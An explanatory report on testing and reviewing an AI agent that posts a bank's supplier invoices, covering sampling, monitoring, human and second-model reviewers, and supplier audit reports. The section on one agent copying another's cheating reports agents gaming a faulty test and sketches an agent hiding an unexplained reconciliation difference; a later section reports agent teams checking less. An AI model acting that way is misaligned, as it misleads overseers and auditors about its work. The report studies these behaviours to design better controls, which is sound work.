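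Variation between runs doesn't rule out testing an AI agent by sampling, because sampling needs only a stable error rate. If the bank's agent gets 1 percent of invoices wrong on Monday and a different 1 percent when the bank reruns the same invoices on Tuesday, its error rate has not changed. Auditors have always sampled the work of clerks, who also make different mistakes on different days. Because of this variation, the auditor has to test the agent more like a clerk, using many items, and compare each posting with the correct treatment under accounting rules. Comparing it with a second run of the agent would flag harmless differences and miss any mistake that the agent repeats.

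### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the bank has improved its agent so much that it now posts all 200,000 invoices itself, and an auditor draws some at random. If a share p of the postings is wrong, the chance that one random posting is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most p, the auditor needs a sample large enough that, if the rate were really p, a clean result would occur no more than 5 percent of the time. Solving for n gives:

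n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate)

To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a control fails at most 5 percent of the time, an auditor needs a sample of 59 items with no failures, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4. For a limit of 1 percent, the sample rises to 299. Cutting the tolerable rate to a fifth therefore takes about five times as many items. The size of the population hardly matters, so 299 items would be enough for 200,000 invoices or two million.

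| Postings tested, none wrong | What the result supports at 95 percent confidence | Chance of this clean result if 0.3 percent of postings are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | At most 11 percent wrong | 93 percent |
| 59 | At most 5 percent wrong | 84 percent |
| 299 | At most 1 percent wrong | 41 percent |

If the true error rate is 0.3 percent, the year holds about 600 wrong postings, worth $2.4 million gross at the average of $4,000, and an auditor who checks 25 postings will find no error 93 percent of the time. Missing these errors isn't an audit failure, because $2.4 million is far below the $40 million that counts as material. The risk is that someone reads the clean sample as evidence that the agent makes no mistakes, when even at an error rate of 1 percent the sample would be clean 78 percent of the time.

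A larger sample creates the opposite problem. An agent with an error rate of 0.3 percent is within a limit of 1 percent, yet 59 percent of samples of 299 would contain at least one error and fail a test that allows none. The auditor needs a rule that permits a few errors if the control is bound to make some. A sample of 473 items with one error is enough to support an error rate of at most 1 percent. With 1,700 items and up to ten errors allowed, an agent with an error rate of 0.3 percent passes about 98 times in 100, and one with a rate of 1 percent passes about 5 times. At five minutes an item, checking 1,700 postings takes one person about 140 hours.

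### Errors with a common cause

A random sample of the year's postings lets an auditor estimate an upper limit on the number of wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. The sample doesn't limit their total value in the same way, because an AI agent's errors, unlike a clerk's, can all fall on one kind of invoice and all overstate or all understate the amount.

In the earlier example, the agent booked all 1,600 of the year's software invoices as expenses, a material error of $48 million. Those invoices are 0.8 percent of the 200,000 invoices, so a random sample of 25 misses the error 82 percent of the time, a sample of 59 misses it 62 percent of the time, and a sample of 299 still misses it 9 percent of the time.

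The auditor can do much better with the same effort. Software makes up 6 percent of the $800 million, so a sample of 59 invoices picked in proportion to their value would miss the problem less than 3 percent of the time. An auditor who sorted the invoices by type would find the error by testing a single software invoice. Because an agent tends to treat similar items alike, testing a few from each category can reveal more than testing many at random, provided the categories are the right ones.

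The same tendency can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose an auditor, to save time, checks ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers. If the agent treats every invoice from a supplier the same way, the 300 checks amount to about 30 independent ones, and 30 clean results support only an error rate of "at most 10 percent". The bank's own test on 10,000 old invoices has the same weakness if most of them come from a few large suppliers.

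Running the agent several times doesn't help much when the runs make the same mistake. Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs made results far more consistent, but three runs that all misread software contracts in the same way will agree on the wrong account. If each run were wrong 1 percent of the time, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, but only if the errors were independent.

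### Changes of model during the year

The formula gives one error rate for the whole year, but a bank that changes its agent during the year has several. If the supplier releases four versions and the auditor spreads 299 items evenly among them, each version gets about 75. If the auditor finds no errors in those 75, the sample supports an error rate of at most 4 percent for that version. To support 1 percent for each version, the auditor needs 299 items from each, or about 1,200 in all. The total approaches 4,800 with the 16 changes a year in the earlier example, which include the staff's monthly revisions of the instructions.

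An auditor might reasonably accept the yearly figure if only the total matters, but it can hide a short period with many errors. Suppose a faulty update causes the agent to get 10 percent of invoices wrong for two weeks, until the supplier repairs it. That would produce about 770 errors, or 0.4 percent of the year's postings. A sample of 59 spread over the year would include two or three invoices from those weeks, and about 80 percent of the time it would contain no errors.

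The auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date, the end of the financial year, although the PCAOB requires evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before it. If the bank starts using a new model on 1 December, the opinion depends on a version with one month of history, about 17,000 postings, and samples from the spring concern a system the bank no longer uses. To rely on the control in the audit of the accounts, however, the auditor needs evidence for the entire period of reliance, so the earlier versions used in that period must be tested too.

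### Code that checks the model

One way to reduce the problem is to give the language model less to decide. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting a model reach its result by any route and produce varying output, while a fixed check decides whether the result enters the official record. Before the model runs, staff define which properties of the result matter and what conditions it must meet, and they record the prompt, the model version and the settings.

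At the bank, the agent would propose a posting, and ordinary code would check the supplier, currency and amount against the purchase order, and the accounting period against the delivery date. The code gives the same result every time, so the auditor can test it once and benchmark it. If the agent misread $1,000 as $10,000, the code would catch the error because the purchase order comes from a separate system.

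Mandl and colleagues propose a design for software development and report no error rates, but some experimental evidence supports it. They cite work by Dhage in which several constraints on an agent had mixed effects on repeatability. Most configurations became fully repeatable after Dhage added a fixed format check on the agent's plan before it used any tool. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had two small models reconcile 50 invented cases up to eight times each and required the same four tools in every case. In the 792 runs that qualified for the comparison, the models repeated the decision, the text and every step exactly.

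A fixed check works only if someone can write the rule. Code can compare two amounts, but it can't easily tell whether a software contract creates an asset, because that depends on what the contract gives the bank. Where the bank uses a language model because no simple rule exists, a fixed check will test the form of the answer but not the judgment. The bank could still use code to send those invoices to a person, as with the rule for software invoices, but that wouldn't show how often people catch the errors.

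### Fixed test sets and tolerances set in advance

For the decisions the model still makes, the bank can keep the 10,000 past invoices from its threshold test and rerun them after every change. Most of the effort in the 1,700-item test goes into working out the right answers, which the accountants need to do only once for a fixed set. Emett and colleagues include such test populations among the leading ways to show that an AI control is reliable.

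*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, contains a simple measure for comparing versions. It is the share of test requests on which the outcome changes from one version to the next:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for it. If a new version changes the ledger account on 90 of 10,000 invoices, D is 0.9 percent, and the accountants need to look at only those 90. A positive D is a reason to look, not necessarily a failure, because a change may be an improvement. The bank should first run the old version twice, because if it differs from itself on 50 invoices, most of the 90 may be ordinary variation. D does not count mistakes that both versions make, so finding those requires comparing the outcomes with the known answers.

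The framework calls for a fresh set of test requests alongside the permanent one. If staff adjust the agent's instructions until it passes the permanent set, they will end up with an agent that is good at that test but not necessarily at handling other requests. The old invoices in the permanent set also can't test how the agent handles new suppliers.

A fixed set is useful only if a change triggers the test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that keep an updated model out of use until it meets set standards. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and has the company suspend the agent whenever the supplier releases a new version, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after a new validation. It allows no exceptions for the riskiest uses. The suspension is needed because a supplier's release isn't an event in the company's own change control, so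 nothing else would catch it. But suspending the bank's agent would leave 800 invoices a day to be processed by hand, and the bank may no longer employ the clerks to do it. If the bank can stay on a fixed version, it can avoid the suspension by testing the new version alongside the old one. Otherwise, it may find out about the change only after it has happened.

The bank also has to decide what counts as passing before it sees the results. Khatchadourian and Franco use a tolerance of 5 percent on figures, which they describe as reflecting accounting materiality. But materiality concerns the total, and a tolerance for single items has to be much tighter unless the errors are known to offset each other. With a 5 percent tolerance on each invoice, an agent that overstated every one by just under 5 percent would pass on all 200,000 and misstate the bank's expenses by almost $40 million, the auditor's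 entire threshold. A rule that waits for repeated failures can also be too lenient. In an example from COSO's guidance, a forecasting model needs retraining or replacement only after its error exceeds the limit in two consecutive periods. That makes sense for a forecast, which is sometimes wrong by chance, but with monthly checks on the invoice agent, about 33,000 postings would go through before the rule required action.

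### Whether continuous monitoring should replace periodic tests

The case for replacing sampling is that the agent records everything it does, so the bank does not need to infer from a few dozen postings what happened in the other 199,000. Software can examine every posting daily, apply fixed rules, track how many postings staff later reverse, and rerun the test set each night. A faulty update would then show up within a day, while a yearly or quarterly test might miss it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, describes continuous regression testing as the only reliable defence against gradual changes in a hosted model, because ordinary IT monitoring looks for errors and delays, and a model can give slightly worse answers without causing either.

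Monitoring a model for changes can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one word fragment in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely fragments. They then compare the average probabilities with earlier ones. In their experiments, this method detected changes as small as one step of additional training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, against $332 for repeating a standard set of exam questions. However, only 23 percent of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities, and the method detects that a model has changed, not whether the change affects invoices.

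The main weakness of monitoring is that nobody has the right answers for today's invoices, so the bank has to watch substitutes, such as the agent's confidence score or its agreement with a second run or a second model. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sorts answers by consistency and correctness, and points out that signals based on agreement cannot detect answers that are consistent but wrong. The misbooked software invoices belong in this group because they got the same wrong account on every run, with scores of 0.99. Discussing COSO's suggested measures, KPMG says a company has to validate a confidence score before using it as evidence.

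Records can also agree perfectly when they are defective. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the logs of 48 runs, and the altered logs still agreed with each other completely. Checking for the tools each task required caught half of the deletions, and only a comparison with a separate record of what had run caught them all.

A monitor may also raise so many false alerts that staff stop reading them carefully. Suppose it flags 90 percent of wrong postings and, by mistake, 5 percent of right ones. With 600 errors in the year, it produces 540 useful alerts and 9,970 false ones. That is 42 each working day, of which about one in 19 is real. The bank could raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.5 percent of right postings. If it then catches half the wrong ones, staff get about five alerts a day and almost a quarter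 are real, but 300 errors go undetected. The right setting depends on what a missed error costs, so a bank might use the lower threshold for software contracts and the higher one for stationery.

Tests for changes in the model have the same problem. At a significance level of 1 percent, an hourly test will raise about 88 false alarms a year when nothing has changed. A daily test will raise about four, but it can delay detection of a real change by up to a day.

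Emett and colleagues think that ongoing monitoring may miss a gradual loss of accuracy, so they also recommend separate evaluations, which the arithmetic supports. Monitoring is better than periodic testing at showing that something has changed and when, but it can't establish how often the agent is wrong, because that takes a sample for which people have worked out the answers. The bank could reasonably replace its routine quarterly tests with a sample check whenever the monitor signals a change, plus one each year in case the monitor has missed something.

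The monitor is then a control too, and under AS 2201 the auditor has to test a control directly, so a year without alerts doesn't prove that it works. The bank can plant invoices with known errors and count how many the monitor flags. If the bank plants 59 and the monitor flags them all, the formula supports a miss rate of at most 5 percent for errors like the planted ones.

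## Whether people or other AI systems catch the errors

A sample shows roughly how often an AI agent is wrong, but it doesn't correct errors in the postings outside the sample. For those, a company depends on a clerk, a loan officer or a second AI system noticing mistakes as they come up. Recent tests give a fair idea of how many mistakes there are, but there is much less evidence on how many of them reviewers catch, especially in accounting.

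### How often AI gets accounting work wrong

For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had 42 accounting experts write 160 month-end tasks set in ten invented companies. The tasks included reconciling accounts, posting supplier bills and accruing expenses. The average task required 7.5 files and had 13.7 pass-or-fail grading criteria. Nine leading models tried each task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it got only 2.6 percent of the tasks (about four) fully right on all eight attempts.

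Matching an invoice to an order is much simpler than the tasks behind these scores, so they don't mean that the example bank's agent would get 44 percent of invoices wrong. In a software vendor's test described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the same model could score 92 percent at picking the right account for a bank charge but only 30 to 40 percent at creating a complete journal entry. GPT-4, by then an old model, scored 19.8 percent overall.

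The errors that remain in the best models are mostly errors of judgment. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested models on journal entries for crypto-assets. The amounts were correct 97.8 percent of the time, but the best model got only 57 percent of the entries completely right in at least one of three attempts. The usual faults were a wrong account or a missing line. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which covers spreadsheets for financial analysis, misread instructions and poor professional judgment caused 85 percent of the failed attempts by Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52 percent for weaker agents. The figures usually add up despite such errors, so a reviewer can't find them by checking the totals.

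How staff compare with the models is less clear. Benchek and colleagues scored the models against experts' answers, so their results don't show how an ordinary bookkeeper would do in the same time. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and studied records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI closed the books 7.5 days sooner each month, and their ledgers used 12 percent more distinct accounts. Choi and Xie count the extra accounts as better reporting, but items can still be recorded in the wrong accounts when a ledger has more of them.

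The firms in the study had chosen to adopt AI, and they may have been better run to begin with. Choi and Xie therefore ran a pilot experiment that gave AI help to some participants at random. Those participants categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others. AI probably helps people do this task better, but the experiment doesn't show whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

### Whether loan officers improve on the AI

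Lending is easier to study, because borrowers eventually repay or default. Liu (2022) and Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) both found that machine underwriting outperformed human underwriters. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines loan officers who see the AI's recommendation and then make the final decision, at a small-business lender in China that had let AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender brought loan officers back because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applicants.

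For each loan made in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with the estimated profit on the AI's terms. On average, the officers lowered profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, though they did better than the AI on 52 percent of the loans. The AI had recommended rejection for 61 percent of the loans that the officers approved. The data cover only approved loans, so they leave out any bad loans that officers rejected against the AI's advice.

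The officers did better when they used information that was hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why someone had sued the business. They did worse with personal acquaintances, with complex applications, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might still need approvals to meet a weekly target. Fatigue had a smaller effect.

In July 2024, the lender began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated its officers. After that, personal connections harmed their decisions less, and the officers made better use of their extra information. But complexity and fatigue hurt their performance more than before. Accountability probably made the officers try harder, which uses up attention faster, so a company that holds reviewers accountable for errors should also give them fewer items to review.

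### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

People tend to accept an automated answer even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. A clerk at the example bank makes an error of commission by approving the wrong account that the agent suggested, and an error of omission by overlooking a duplicate invoice because the agent raised no exception.

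A wrong AI suggestion can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Clerks may do better on routine items, because checking most invoices is easier than reading a mammogram, but deciding whether a software contract creates an asset may be closer to the radiologists' task.

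Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. That suggests a bank's trained clerks would be less prone to the bias than online workers.

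The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if the correction took extra work. If the bank's clerks can approve an entry with one click but must fill in a form to change it, the form will discourage corrections.

In accounting, less experienced staff seem to be weaker reviewers. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi teaches, senior accountants in the Choi and Xie study stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff often accepted answers that the software had flagged as uncertain. The bank's review queue consists mostly of low-confidence invoices, and companies tend to give that kind of job to junior staff. In a 2026 survey reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey*, 40 percent of workers said they reviewed AI output every time, and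 35 percent said they did so rarely or only occasionally.

### What makes reviewers check more carefully

Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the agent shows that an invoice lists 12 laptops and the delivery record lists 10, the clerk can confirm the mismatch in seconds. But if the agent writes a paragraph on why a software contract is an expense, the clerk has to read the contract to check it, which is most of the original task.

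A model's explanation can also leave out the real cause of its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, approved a loan application written in flawless English and rejected the same application when it contained language errors. Across 2,191 cases, the effect on approvals was small, about 3.5 percentage points. But the model mentioned the writing in only 1 percent of its explanations, so a loan officer who reviewed them would almost never learn of the bias.

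How reviewers are paid affects whether they want explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations.

Encouraging doubt seems to work better. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports that loan underwriters in an earlier randomised experiment made better decisions when the software showed them carefully chosen signals, even though this left out some of the AI's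 information.

Another method is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, which has reduced over-reliance in several studies. At the bank, a clerk would choose the ledger account before seeing the agent's choice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that the benefit may not carry over to accountants, since compulsory checks can become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view. The method also takes back most of the time the agent saves, so the bank would probably reserve it for invoices that require judgment, such as those for software contracts.

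### How many minutes each invoice gets

The bank's agent handles 200,000 invoices a year, or about 800 each working day. Suppose two clerks each spend six hours a day reviewing the invoices it refers to them. They have 40 to review each day if it refers 5 percent, and 160 if it refers 20 percent.

In the bank's test on 10,000 old invoices, the agent was wrong on 80 of the 8,000 with the highest scores and on 100 of the next 1,000. Suppose it was also wrong on 100 of the following 500 and on 200 of the 500 with the lowest scores. At these rates, the agent would give 9,600 wrong answers a year before any review. The table shows how many of them stay in the ledger.

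| | 5 percent referred | 20 percent referred |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices to review each day | 40 | 160 |
| Minutes for each, with two clerks | 18 | 4.5 |
| Minutes for each, with one clerk | 9 | 2.25 |
| Wrong postings a year that no clerk sees | 5,600 | 1,600 |
| Wrong suggestions a year in the queue | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors left if clerks catch 90 percent of those | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Errors left if clerks catch half of those | 7,600 | 5,600 |

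Referring more invoices to clerks helps much only if they still have time to check them carefully. If they do, the longer queue reduces the remaining errors from 6,000 to 2,400. If clerks check carefully at 40 invoices a day but carelessly at 160, the longer queue reduces errors only to 5,600, and the bank pays for four times as many reviews.

The averages also understate the workload at month-end. If a third of each month's invoices arrive in its last three working days, the 20 percent queue grows to about 370 invoices a day, and two clerks have less than two minutes for each. The bank could add staff on those days or postpone invoices that don't affect the month's accounts.

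### Correct answers that reviewers reject

Reviewers can also add errors by overruling the AI when it is right. The 20 percent queue contains 32,000 correct suggestions a year. If clerks wrongly change 5 percent of them, they add 1,600 errors, as many as the agent makes on all the invoices it posts by itself. A bank that measures only how often its clerks override the agent can't tell good overrides from bad ones, so it needs accountants to work out the right answer for a sample of overrides.

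Highly experienced staff may be especially prone to discounting good advice that rests on AI output. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), experienced auditors ranked data analytics and IT, which their firms now emphasise, among their weakest skills. Auditors who feel threatened by this discount such advice defensively, according to Gies College of Business (2026) at the University of Illinois. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, say less experienced accountants may rely on the AI when its confidence is low or make too little use of its suggestions.

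In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow advice from a banker and an AI together than from the AI alone. A reviewer's name therefore increases trust, which is a problem if the reviewer approved the advice without checking it.

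### Whether a second model catches what the first one missed

If people are short of time, another AI system could do some of the checking. COSO's guidance lists "multi-model validation" among the leading ways to make an AI control reliable. This means comparing the AI's output with that of an independent model or rule-based software. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a demonstration on invoices from several suppliers, in which critic agents found extraction errors that later steps would have processed without warning. AI reviewers can therefore catch real accounting errors, but one demonstration can't establish how many they miss.

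AI checks work best when the AI has something definite to check against. Benchek and colleagues used a language model to grade their accounting tests, and three experts marked 1,687 criteria to test its grades. Of the 867 criteria that the experts marked as not met, the model also marked 839, or 97 percent, as not met. But the model had an expert's criteria for every task, and the bank has nothing like that for a new invoice.

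Without such a key, the benefit depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, and that the overlap is greater among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judge which of two answers is better. They calculated how many independent judges a group is worth from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

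n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten judges count as ten. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five small open models two styles of prompt each. The correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would by chance.

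Suppose the example bank uses two models to decide whether each software invoice is an expense or an asset, and each model is wrong on 8 percent of the year's 1,600 invoices. The bank accepts an answer when the models agree and sends the rest to a person. The chance that both models are wrong on an invoice is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is 0.08 and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.56 |
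|---|---|---|
| Invoices on which the models agree | 1,364 | 1,496 |
| Wrong answers among those | 10 | 76 |
| Invoices that go to a person | 236 | 104 |

One model alone would get 128 invoices wrong. Adding a second model would leave ten of those errors if the two models' errors were independent, but 76 if they were strongly correlated. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would prefer the correlated pair, because its models agree on 94 percent of invoices, compared with 85 percent for the independent pair.

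Hossain and colleagues found that large commercial models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with each other, but that a mixed group isn't always more accurate. Eleven models of both kinds reached 91.5 percent by majority vote, while the three large models alone reached 93.3 percent. A different type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and AI systems built specifically to make judgments tended to be wrong on the same items. These tests are not about accounting, but in *Crypto Accounting Bench* every family of models also failed in the same way. The bank's safest cross-check is therefore the fixed code that compares an invoice with its purchase order. For judgments that code can't make, the bank should measure how often both models are wrong on invoices whose right answers it knows.

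The bank can catch some shared mistakes with little extra work by asking each model whether a contract is an expense and, separately, whether it is an asset. If a model answers yes to both, a person should look at the contract. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) separates cases in which two models accept both a false claim and the true one from cases in which they accept the false claim and reject the true one. The check doesn't catch the second kind, because each model's answers are consistent.

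The error rate a bank gives the checking model can also affect how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), language models reviewed drafts, 30 percent of which contained an error. When the instructions put the error rate at 3 percent, the models looked up no sources in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the drafts. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review and let no wrong figures through. A checker that assumes the agent is 99 percent accurate may therefore do little checking.

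### When one agent copies another's cheating

AI agents increasingly work in groups and build on each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one of them cheats. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents usually cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

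Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that read it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated as well. A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early enough. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the cheat was marked as accepted. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied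 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The closest equivalent in finance is a reconciliation that the software accepts only when the difference is zero. If $3,000 remains unexplained, an agent could report it or hide it with an entry to a miscellaneous account. If the software marks that entry as accepted, the entry becomes a precedent for the agent that does next month's reconciliation.

These cheating rates may not apply to accounting. Vaid used only programming tasks, planted the first cheat in most experiments and designed every problem so that honest work failed a test, whereas a bank's agent can usually send a difficult item to a clerk. The rate also varied greatly between tasks. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30 percent on one problem, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

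Vaid recommends accepting agents' work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, though Vaid has not tested this. The bank could keep wrong entries in its audit log for investigators but leave them out of the examples its agents consult.

### Teams of agents that check less

Groups of agents can also do worse without any cheating. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers. In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents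 had to choose which mattered more.

The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The share of sepsis patients caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. In a statistical analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

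Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Two other changes worked much better, together raising the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. One agent was made responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start.

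The result fits COSO's advice to give each tool a named owner with real authority over it. If the example bank used separate agents to read, match and post invoices, an agent or employee responsible for the finished entry would have a reason to compare it with the original invoice. That comparison could reveal that the currency had been lost, as in the earlier 10,000-euro example.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they used a conflict between safety and cost that had no right answer, whereas most invoices have one. The evidence was weaker on their other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender, teams and single agents differed by 3 to 17 points in safety scores, but less checking consistently explained the gap for only one model. On consulting proposals, which are closer to office work, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most of the other models.

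Finance teams have a similar conflict when managers want the books closed quickly and correctly, so the problem could appear there. Before replacing its single agent with a team, the bank could plant errors in 500 old invoices, including some that arise only in handoffs between steps. It could then compare how many errors the single agent and the team miss.

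## Whether a company can vouch for a model it did not build

The example bank writes its invoice agent's instructions, sets the posting threshold and chooses which invoices go to a clerk. But the agent runs on a language model from a supplier, which does not share the training data or code and can release a new version at any time. The bank's managers still have to vouch for controls that depend on that model.

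Companies that outsource their payroll have a milder form of this problem. A manager needs evidence that the pay figures in the ledger are right, but doesn't need to know how the payroll firm wrote its software. Much of that evidence comes from the payroll firm's auditor. A company that uses a language model has to produce most of the evidence itself.

### What a supplier's audit report covers

A payroll firm may have thousands of customers, and their auditors can't all inspect it. So the firm pays one auditor to examine its controls and gives customers the resulting System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. Its *SOC for Service Organizations Engagements* (2026) points out that a company that outsources work still has to identify, assess and manage the risks itself.

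A SOC 1 report covers the supplier's controls that bear on its customers' financial reporting. AICPA's guide for auditors, *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization (SOC 1®)* (2017), gives the example of a firm that processes medical claims for companies that insure their own staff. Those companies use its data to record their claims expense and what they still owe, so its mistakes end up in their accounts. A SOC 2 report deals with security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as the *Journal of Accountancy* explains. Suppliers can leave out any of these except security. Either report can be Type 1, which covers the design of the controls at one date, or Type 2, which also tests how they worked over a period. The bank would want a Type 2 SOC 1 report for its year-end conclusion.

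Microsoft, Amazon and Google have long issued SOC 1 reports on their cloud platforms, through which a bank can rent language models. The bank has to check that the report lists the service it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised SOC 2 reports on their own services, but these cover security much more than a customer's accounting records.

A SOC report also lists controls that the customer must run for the supplier's controls to be enough. For example, a payroll firm might assume that only authorised managers submit working hours. For a language model, the list would include restricting access, approving changes to the instructions and checking outputs before they reach the ledger. The customer is therefore responsible for almost everything that decides whether an invoice goes to the right account.

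If the bank rents its agent from a software company that rents the model from a developer, the software company's report may leave out the developer's controls. The bank would then need the developer's report too, or its own tests to cover the gap. The AICPA's 2023 guide added examples on identifying and evaluating a supplier's own suppliers, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2024).

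The supplier's report may also leave part of the bank's year uncovered. Suppose the report covers the twelve months to 30 September and the bank's year ends on 31 December. In the last three months, the agent handles about 50,000 invoices worth $200 million. Suppliers usually send a "bridge letter" stating that their controls have not changed materially since the report, but no auditor tests that statement. Under AS 2201, the bank's auditor has to ask what has changed, and has to do more work if the gap is longer or the service is more important.

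If the supplier releases four versions of its model a year, it will probably release one during those three months. The bridge letter could omit the new version and still be accurate, because a new model that went through the same approval steps does not change the supplier's controls.

### Why a clean report is weak evidence of accuracy

In both kinds of SOC examination, the auditor reports on the supplier's description of its system and on the design and operation of the controls in it (Department of Labor, 2022). Suppose the supplier's control is that engineers test each new model and a director approves its release. The auditor can confirm that the tests took place and the director signed. The new model might still book every software contract as an expense, because nobody at the supplier tested it on software contracts under this bank's accounting policies.

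Accounting firms disagree about how much SOC reports can cover. Baker Tilly thinks a SOC 2 report can address risks particular to AI, including whether outcomes match the supplier's stated commitments and who may retrain a model. But an auditor can check outcomes only against commitments the supplier has made. If the supplier promises 99.9 percent availability and nothing about accuracy, the auditor has no accuracy commitment to test.

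Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* takes the opposite view, that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were never meant to validate accuracy. Sensiba sells an alternative, an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which an accountant carries out specified tests and reports the results without giving an opinion. A test on the bank's own invoices, with the bank's instructions and threshold, would be useful evidence, much more so than a test the supplier commissions on standard invoices for all its customers, because the bank's error rate depends on both the model and the bank's settings.

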